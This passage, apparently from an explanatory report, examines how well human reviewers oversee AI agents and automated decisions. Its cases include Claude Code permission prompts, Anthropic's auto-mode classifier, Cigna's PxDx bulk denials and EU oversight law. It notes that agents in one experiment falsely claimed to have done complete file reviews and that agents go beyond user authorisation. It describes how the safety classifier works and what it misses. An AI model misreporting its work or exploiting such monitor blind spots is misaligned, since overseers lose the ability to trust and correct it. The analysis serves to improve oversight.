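Feedback probably also matters, but the support for it is the weakest because none of these studies varied it. The best evidence comes from the programmers who found more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The bail study shows how errors can persist without feedback. When a released defendant is arrested for a serious crime, the new case usually goes to a different judge, and when a defendant is detained, no one can learn whether detention was necessary. A judge who wrongly distrusts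 people from out of state could keep doing so for an entire career. The manager has the same problem with overpayments because suppliers seldom report them.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to act on what they know. The screeners could overrule most scores on their own, and even with the supervisor rule they closed about a third of the flagged cases without an investigation. The bail judges had the most authority of anyone in these studies, but mostly made things worse when they used it, so a firm that gives its reviewers broad authority without meeting the other conditions may be worse off.

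Reviewers may also be reluctant to use their formal authority if they will be blamed for mistakes. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. An accounts manager who pays on the agents' advice has the same protection, but if she holds a payment because of a half-remembered conversation and is wrong, she has to explain the delay herself.

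## How do companies and laws rely on human review, and what do the records show?

The call screeners in Allegheny County could open a family's records and were usually allowed to overrule the score. People who supervise a commercial AI agent often have much less to work with, such as an on-screen box asking them to allow one step. Companies have published figures on how people answer these requests. Journalists and courts have documented an older system in which an insurer's doctors signed thousands of denials in bulk. European lawmakers have put human review into two major laws.

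### Permission for every step

Claude Code is an agent for writing software, made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask for approval before changing any file or running any command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default purposefully conservative, but notes that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping to ask.

A prompt like this shows the reviewer the action the agent proposes, but not what the agent failed to find out. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder called "old data". The user can see from the command that the files will disappear, but not that the agent skipped a note saying the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts.

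Companies that make AI agents leave most of the checking to users. Mitchell and colleagues observe that these companies tell people to review claims, double-check for mistakes and prevent harm, but that the means of doing this well are "virtually absent" from the products. Anthropic's own advice mostly concerns when to be careful. It recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) and use judgement about which tasks the agent does alone. This helps users decide when to check the agent's work, but it doesn't help them find out what the agent never opened.

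### Why Anthropic cut the number of prompts

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the constant clicking led to approval fatigue. The company therefore added a mode in which a second language model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow risky actions, instead of the user. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without a check. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

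Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. An update dated 22 October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate for individual prompts had reached 97% by then.

The announcement also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals are enough to complete the comparison.

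| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate also fell as the prompts mounted, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more.

The second column matters to a firm that wants a person to check whatever the classifier lets through. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 5% (six commands) of those it missed. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands, even though neither saw the other's decision. A firm that multiplied the two miss rates would expect people to catch about 10 more of the classifier's misses than they did.

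Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a real project might do better. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Still, the task was easier in one respect than noticing a missing fact, because the danger was written in the prompt.

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a language model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

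#### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. The accounts manager, by contrast, gets almost nothing except the agents' explanation.

However, Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's searches, mainly to protect the classifier from hostile text. The designers deliberately accepted that this automated reviewer would lack some information, as human reviewers can. For example, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

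In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that the mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, but its case for the change depends on few people doing so.

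### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and that a 97% approval rate only suggests that people approve without thinking. The rate depends on the share of prompts that deserve rejection (d), the catch rate (c) and the false-alarm rate (f).

approval rate = 1 − [d × c + (1 − d) × f]

Very different reviewers can produce the same figure. Each of the three in this invented example answers 1,000 prompts and approves 970.

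| | Prompts that deserve rejection | Of these, rejected | Sound prompts rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Reviewer who rejects at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |
| Reviewer who sees a third of the problems | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

An approval rate sets an upper limit on the share of prompts deserving rejection that a reviewer could have caught, but calculating that limit requires an audit to show how many there were. If an audit showed that 10% of prompts deserved rejection, a reviewer who rejected 3% could have caught at most 30% of them.

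Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became more careless, that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or that the more sceptical users moved to other settings. The accounts manager's approval rate would also rise if her agents started reporting more of the amendments.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual actions. This at least shows that people using the same product object more often when they are asked to review something different. But users may reject a plan that isn't faulty because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

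### From approving to interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps one by one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's request and its next stop.

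Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but part of the increase in interruptions could occur because users who no longer approve each step can't object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who disliked the product have stopped using it.

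The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Some of these users noticed that the agent lacked a fact and provided it, as firms hope their reviewers will. Claude sorted the reasons, and people couldn't check the underlying conversations because of privacy restrictions. The figures also leave out cases where the agent lacked a fact and nobody noticed, so they can't be used to calculate how often users catch missing information.

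Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people watch a screen for 45 minutes, so after such a long turn the user probably reads the agent's account of its work, much as the accounts manager does. In other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

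The agent can also stop and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Asking helps when the agent recognises that information is missing, but not when it has overlooked something, such as an attachment it never opened.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

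Mitchell and colleagues go further than Anthropic's account of approval fatigue, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to judge each of the agent's steps as an expert would and keep track of a long plan while pursuing her own goal. The agent decides when to ask her and what to show. Her attention and skill decline as she hands over more of the work, which Bainbridge warned would happen to plant operators.

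They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may train agents on signs of user approval, and a tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim. Training could therefore make such summaries more common, which would make careful review less likely. The accounts manager would then see more notes like "matches contract" and fewer that mention an unopened file.

Anthropic's experiment supports the first part of this argument. The fall from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulate is consistent with fatigue, although the announcement doesn't show whether the testers who saw 50 prompts were otherwise similar to the rest. The experiment didn't test for lost skill, which would persist after a night's sleep, while a decline within one session may not.

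Users interrupted agents more often after months of use, which fits less well with the theory that experience simply makes people passive. Mitchell and colleagues may still be right, because a person can interrupt more often and still miss more faults. In the laboratory study of silent code defects, frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones. To find out whether people miss more as they gain experience, a company would have to plant faults in the work the same people review in their first week and again after a year.

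The feedback loop is the least tested part. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, and none of the figures from Claude Code provide direct evidence about it.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that need the person's permission. The shift from approving actions to interrupting them shows that people do adapt, but a habit can save effort without catching more faults. Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic agree that frequent prompts tire people out. Anthropic's answer is to give most of the decisions to another model, while Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign products and jobs around what people can attend to.

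### Signing insurance denials in bulk

Coding agents are too new to show what happens when an organisation relies on human sign-off for years. The American health insurer Cigna is an older example, though it did not involve AI agents. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former Cigna officials to describe a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

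Many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically, a nurse screens the claim before the medical director examines it. Cigna's PxDx system used software to compare the codes on each bill with Cigna's list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it considered each one acceptable. If they didn't match, the claim went to a medical director, who could sign a batch of denials without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

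Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At three minutes each, they would have taken her about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

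#### A blood test and its missing history

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna then paid.

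The source record contained the decisive facts, which were his symptoms and the test result. A reviewer could not have learned them from a procedure code and a diagnosis code, however carefully he read them. The second doctor's decision shows that consulting the record isn't always enough either, because he asked whether there had been an earlier deficiency, not whether this test had been reasonable.

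#### Why nobody opened the files

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It was paying for all of these tests without review, and it estimated that PxDx would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per rejected claim, probably less than a proper review would have cost. Paying every claim or rejecting some through PxDx was therefore probably cheaper than having a doctor study each one. Cigna added the test to the list.

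Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If that was right, patients would not have appealed about 19 in 20 wrong denials, and Cigna's doctors would have learned little about their mistakes.

#### Cigna's reply

When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect". Cigna (2023) later said that the software only matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna says that it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, after patients have been treated, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims. According to the statement, medical directors review the mismatches, physicians can resubmit a claim with another diagnosis code, most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, and the savings go to Cigna's clients.

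The 94% approval rate measures how often the codes matched, before any doctor was involved. Like other approval rates, it doesn't show whether the review mattered. To show that, Cigna would have to report how many mismatched claims the doctors decided to pay and how long they spent on them, but its statement includes neither figure. Cigna's point about the technology is fair, and it makes the case more relevant to other systems, because the weakness lay in what the doctors saw and how long they spent on it.

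#### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that PxDx had never handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna had testified that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and these three had none. Cigna (2025) notes in its answer to the complaint that the order also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits.

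The other three could continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The court has not ruled on whether Cigna did anything wrong.

One of the three plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). On 24 August, both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which asked to extend the deadline for the patients' request for class-action status to 29 October 2026. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

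### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits, and AI safety components in products such as machinery. The Act does not list approving suppliers' invoices as a high-risk use.

The article first requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

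Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but requiring awareness of one is a modest demand. The students in the prescribing experiment had also read a warning, yet they missed most of the errors that had no alert. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that such frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

The duty to make a system's limits understandable could do more to help reviewers notice missing information if regulators read it as applying to each case, because the provider would then have to show which files the system did not open. If the duty covers only general documentation, a provider could comply by stating that the system sometimes overlooks attachments.

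The article has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate verification matters, given that a second person added little on the flight simulator when both shared a screen.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, there will be no record of how companies comply with Article 14 or whether their overseers catch more errors.

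### When human involvement counts under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

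Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a bank can't escape it just by paying someone to confirm every refusal. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies an automatic result without any real influence on it doesn't count.

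The last of those requirements, to consider all the relevant data, isn't met when a loan officer sees only an agent's summary and the summary leaves out the applicant's new job. PxDx review, as ProPublica describes it, probably wouldn't meet it either, though the GDPR didn't govern those claims.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection of Article 22 to cases where a human makes the final decision later. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a credit score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have owed her that protection, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

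According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This is similar to an approval rate, but the court wanted to know whether the score settled the outcome, not whether it was right. A rate near 100% is good evidence that the score settled the outcome, though not proof, because a lender who studied every file independently might reach the same result nearly every time.

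The judgment doesn't define when staff rely too strongly on an agent's recommendation. A company whose staff depart from the recommendation in 3% of cases therefore can't tell from the judgment whether those staff make the decision. It would have a better argument that they do if it could show that they opened the source records and sometimes changed the outcome because of what they found. Meeting a target for overrides wouldn't show this, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

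### Do such rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from different countries. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement.

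Green argues that all of them rest on an ability that people mostly lack. Experiments and field studies show that people often fail to spot an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right, so human oversight doesn't provide the promised protection. Promising it still lets an agency answer objections to a flawed system by pointing to the official who has the last word. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

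How convincing this is depends partly on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would use the flawed system anyway, even a reviewer who catches one error in five does some good. If the system is acceptable only because a person signs off, weak review can leave people worse off than having no system. Cigna's handling of claims for the nerve test looks like the second case. The company had been paying every claim, and it could start rejecting thousands a year because a doctor's electronic signature appeared to satisfy the requirement for medical review. A former official told ProPublica that some colleagues thought the practice was in a legal grey zone but that the legal department approved it.

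Green's claim about people's abilities is too strong if it covers every form of review. The screeners in Allegheny County corrected for many wrong scores because they worked from the records. His demand for evidence still holds, because an agency could only have learned that its screeners were good at this by measuring their performance.

Defenders of review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors, including accountability. If a named person must decide, the people affected know whom to ask for reasons, and a court can question that person. The Cigna case supports this to a degree. Its plaintiffs can still sue over PxDx largely because the company had promised that a medical director would decide. The requirement did little for patients when the claims came in, but it has given them a legal argument, though three years later no court has ruled on it.

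Others argue that dignity entitles a person who loses a job or a benefit to have another human consider their situation, even if a machine would decide more accurately. This is a reason to keep human decision-makers however few errors they catch. But it can't justify a nominal review, because a doctor who signs a batch of 50 cases without opening a person's file gives that person no more consideration than software alone would.

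The right to appeal is perhaps the best reply, because it changes what the reviewer knows. Van Terheyden brought his own case to the outside doctor, who had his full medical record and only one decision to make. Van Terheyden, who had the most reason to do so, gave the doctor both private information and a source record. Green's evidence mostly concerns officials who check a stream of recommendations, so it applies less to this kind of review.

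Appeals can correct only errors that someone has the knowledge and energy to contest. Cigna expected one patient in 20 to appeal, and nobody would appeal the overpaid invoice.

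## Which changes make gaps easier to catch?

A firm can help its accounts manager find the missing amendment by changing the record it shows on her screen or the task it gives her. The evidence on changing the record is more recent and covers AI-written drafts, while the evidence on changing the task is mostly older and comes from simpler aids.

### Asking about one fact at a time

A second language model could compare the draft with its source and report anything missing. Fox and colleagues tested this on doctors' notes. They made flawed copies of sound notes by removing, adding or altering a fact, then had a model score each version against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight ways of instructing the model, it gave the flawed copy the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, counting ties as half, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had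 been removed, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In real use there is no sound copy of a note to compare it with. When the model rated single notes from 0 to 10, the best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the sound ones. A yes-or-no question that also covered completeness flagged about 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the model has a passage to check when a statement is wrong, but not when something is missing. Asking more insistently therefore produces more flags on both sound and flawed notes. Letting the model reason at length before answering helped it somewhat to catch omissions, but helped more with added and altered content, so the difference between the two grew.

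They did better when they replaced the question "is anything missing?" with many small questions about things that should be there. Their procedure has four steps.

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
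3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

#### One note, fact by fact

Suppose a patient with an infected shin mentions that she is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin, and the AI draft leaves this out. (A missing clindamycin allergy was one of the study's test cases, but the other details are invented.) The list has 38 facts, including these four.

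| Fact from the transcript | Grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic to clindamycin | Critical | Absent |
| Redness on the left shin for three days | Critical | Present |
| Return at once if a fever starts | Critical | Present |
| Noticed the redness while gardening | Peripheral | Absent |

If the other 34 facts are present, the note contains 36 of 38, or 95%. That is also the average for sound notes in the study, so a tool that reported only the percentage would give the doctor no reason to worry. The rule in the fourth step flags the note and names the allergy. In one part of the test, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, while a cut-off based on the percentage caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

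The procedure fails if the draft omits an allergy from the allergy list but mentions it in the treatment plan. The model finds the fact and passes the note, although a colleague who looks only at the list will miss it. The rule flagged none of the 57 notes that still stated the missing fact in full elsewhere.

#### What the flags cost

Fox and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, in which they used one long prompt to have a single model both list the facts and check them.

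| | Separate checks | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with any omission, flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission, flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | about $0.05 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score |

Both versions miss most omissions, catching about the same share of them as the physicians who checked AI-drafted patient messages. The benchmark may also favour the separate checks, because the researchers built it by a similar procedure. In ten cases where the separate checks and the best ordinary design disagreed, a physician who didn't know which was which agreed with the separate checks every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, whose company builds evaluation tools.

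On 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, the same thresholds produced higher false-alarm rates, 22.4% for the separate checks and 44.2% for the single prompt. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. They had found a verified omission in 87 of 565 such notes, or 15%. At those rates, a clinic that checked 1,000 notes would get about 50 correct flags and 44 false ones, and would miss about 104 notes with an omission. To choose the threshold, the clinic would also need a set of its own notes that clinicians had already checked.

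A firm could also give its human reviewers a list of facts, but how reviewers answer may matter as much as the list. When Fox and colleagues gave a model the facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When the model had to answer separately for each fact on a similar list, it reached 0.79. Nobody has shown that the same holds for people, who can tick boxes without looking, but asking reviewers about each fact may still work better than showing them the list beside a single "approve" button.

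The list can include only what the source contains. If a model made the list from the contract that the second agent opened, every item would be correct, but the March amendment would be missing. This method suits facts that someone recorded but that were left out of a summary. When no agent looked for a fact, the list has to come from somewhere else, such as the firm's knowledge of what a payment depends on.

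### Pointing the reviewer to the source

Other tools show the reviewer passages of the source record that the summary may have left out. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored every sentence of a medical record for how important it is and how likely the summary is to have missed it. The reviewer sees the sentences that score above the threshold for each.

CARE sets the two thresholds together, using documents whose omissions another model has already labelled. The aim is to keep the average share of a document's omissions that go unflagged at or below a chosen limit, which was 15% in the main tests. CARE met this limit on all five collections of documents. But the limit applies only to the average, so CARE can still miss the most important fact in a particular record.

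Meeting the target also requires a lot of reading when records are long. The tool had to show 29% of the source sentences for consultation transcripts, but 62% to 72% for hospital records and scientific articles. A reviewer who has to read two thirds of a record may as well read all of it. With a less demanding target, reviewers would read less but miss more.

#### Three clinicians with and without flags

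Three clinicians, who all co-wrote the study, did 75 reviews, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They marked important source content missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the clinician or flagged by the tool | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by the tool | – | 56.7% |
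| Marked by the clinician but not flagged | – | 22.3% |

Detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in the average review time of about 11 minutes. However, the 79.0% includes every omission the tool flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians' own detection rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

It is also unclear whether the summaries improved more with the flags. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both groups, according to an automated check. The clinicians saw about 25 flags per review, and fewer than one in five pointed to a true omission. The sentences the clinicians marked themselves were no more likely to point to one, so the labels may have been based on a stricter standard than the clinicians used. The study used an earlier version of the tool, and a larger trial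 would need to score the finished summaries.

#### Learning what belongs in a summary

CARE relies on a language model to judge what is important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses clinicians' past decisions instead. The researchers trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions with clinician-written summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would cover. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the tool shows the reviewer any that the summary leaves out.

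Two clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which tool had produced the suggestions. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.32 for a tool that used a language model to judge importance. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84, compared with 0.68 for the language-model tool. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary.

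These figures measure how many of the tool's suggestions were right, not how many omissions it missed. To count the missed omissions, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. Lin and colleagues also didn't test whether reviewers do better with the tool than without it. A model trained on past summaries will probably miss the kinds of information those summaries tended to omit. If the firm's staff seldom mentioned amendments in their payment notes, a tool trained on those notes might rank the March email near the bottom.

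Both tools need the full source record, so neither can find a price agreed by telephone. They could help the manager if an agent had read the amendment but a later summary had left it out, or if nobody had opened the attachment but the firm had fed its mailbox into the tool.

### Required fields in a handoff

Hospitals have long had to deal with information lost between doctors at the end of a shift. The I-PASS programme gives every handoff the same five parts, which *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by the receiver.

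A fixed format can expose a gap because missing information leaves a visibly empty field, which free text would not. In the last part of the format, the incoming doctor also repeats the main points, which gives the outgoing doctor a chance to notice what did not get across.

The main evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014), in which researchers introduced the programme among doctors in training at nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. All 14 elements that the researchers had chosen in advance appeared more often in handoffs afterwards, and spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

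The hospitals compared results before and after the change, so something else may have improved at the same time. This is less likely because harm that the hospitals could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if the benefit came from better communication. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior staff and a campaign to keep it going, so the results don't show what the form would achieve by itself.

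Staff also have to keep using I-PASS, a structured format for patient handoffs. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the programme's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handoff elements were still better than before the intervention after 18 months. Hospital readmission rates did not change significantly, so more complete handoffs did not clearly lead to better patient outcomes.

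For the invoices, the firm could require the second agent to fill in three fields: the price, the documents it opened, and where it searched for amendments. The manager would learn much more from "Amendments: not searched" than from "matches contract". The amendments field also works when the agent overlooked the attachment, because the firm bases the field on what it knows about contracts, not on the files the agent read.

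An agent can fill in a field wrongly, though, just as many agents in the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues falsely claimed to have done complete reviews. The software should therefore fill in the list of opened documents from its own log. The log can show which files the agent never opened, but not whether it understood the files it opened. The form also covers only the kinds of facts its designers thought of.

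### Giving reviewers a procedure

In addition to a form that specifies what the agent reports, reviewers can use inspection methods from software engineering, which specify how to look for gaps. Before programmers start work, colleagues often inspect the requirements, a document that describes what the software must do. A missing requirement is as hard to notice in that document as a missing amendment is on an invoice.

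Porter and Votta (1994) proposed giving each reviewer a "scenario", a specific procedure for finding one class of defects. One scenario in this line of work covers missing and ambiguous information. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students inspected requirements with scenarios, with a general checklist or with no prescribed method. Students using scenarios found more of the faults than the others did, and those using checklists did no better than those with no prescribed method.

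This is consistent with the results for lists of facts, because the lists in the study by Fox and colleagues named specific facts. An item on a general checklist, such as "Are the requirements complete?", only repeats the question that the models could not answer. A scenario, like a list of facts, is specific, because it gives the reviewer a specific task.

The accounts manager's scenario for missing terms might have three steps:

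- Write down the date of the newest document that sets a price for this supplier.
- Search the mailbox for messages from the supplier after that date.
- Compare the invoice with the latest price found.

She would find the amendment even if she had never considered that one might exist. The search takes her about six minutes per invoice, so she can't do it for all of them.

The students' work was artificial, but when Porter and Votta replicated the experiment with professional developers, they also did best with scenarios. In both experiments, the meetings where reviewers pooled their findings brought no net gain, because the groups found some new faults but forgot to report others that a member had already found. Two reviewers may therefore find more faults by following different procedures than by discussing the same document.

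Like a form, a scenario helps only if someone has foreseen the kind of gap. For example, a procedure for finding amendments won't reveal that the supplier delivered only 900 valves.

### Do reviewers stop looking beyond the flags?

Every list, flag and procedure directs reviewers' attention, so it could lead them to neglect everything else. In earlier studies, radiologists who used software to mark cancers found fewer of the ones it missed than radiologists who worked without it, and students prescribing medicines missed more errors when the system gave no alert.

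A rough calculation from CARE's figures shows no sign that the flags made clinicians search the rest of the record less carefully. The tool left 43.3% of the true omissions unflagged. Clinicians using the tool marked 22.3% of all omissions without help from a flag, or about half of the unflagged ones (22.3 / 43.3 = 51%). Clinicians without the tool also marked half of all omissions.

By the same calculation, they marked 67% of the omissions that the tool did flag, and these accounted for almost all of the gain in their own detection. They may have left the other third unmarked because most of the tool's flags were wrong or because they disagreed about what was important.

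This calculation assumes that flagged and unflagged omissions were equally easy to find. If the unflagged ones were easier, the clinicians may have neglected them after all. The 22.3% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 15% to 30%. The three reviewers had helped develop the tool, knew that it missed things, and were told to search the source for missing content. A busy doctor might check only the flags.

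The inspection experiments are also reassuring. Students with scenarios were better at finding the faults their procedure targeted and no worse at finding others.

CARE's reviewers may have differed from the radiologists and the prescribing students in how they interpreted a missing flag or warning. When a system normally warns of dangerous medicines, people can take the absence of a warning to mean that a medicine is safe. CARE's reviewers had an explicit job to do beyond the flags. This is only a plausible explanation, because no study has compared the two arrangements directly. A firm that introduces flags can check their effect by counting how many unflagged gaps its reviewers find before and after the change. The overall catch rate could rise even while that number fell. Reviewers' confidence can't replace the count, because the display of requirements and assumptions made people surer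 of wrong answers without helping them catch more.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The firm could hide the agents' recommendation until the manager has recorded what she would do herself.

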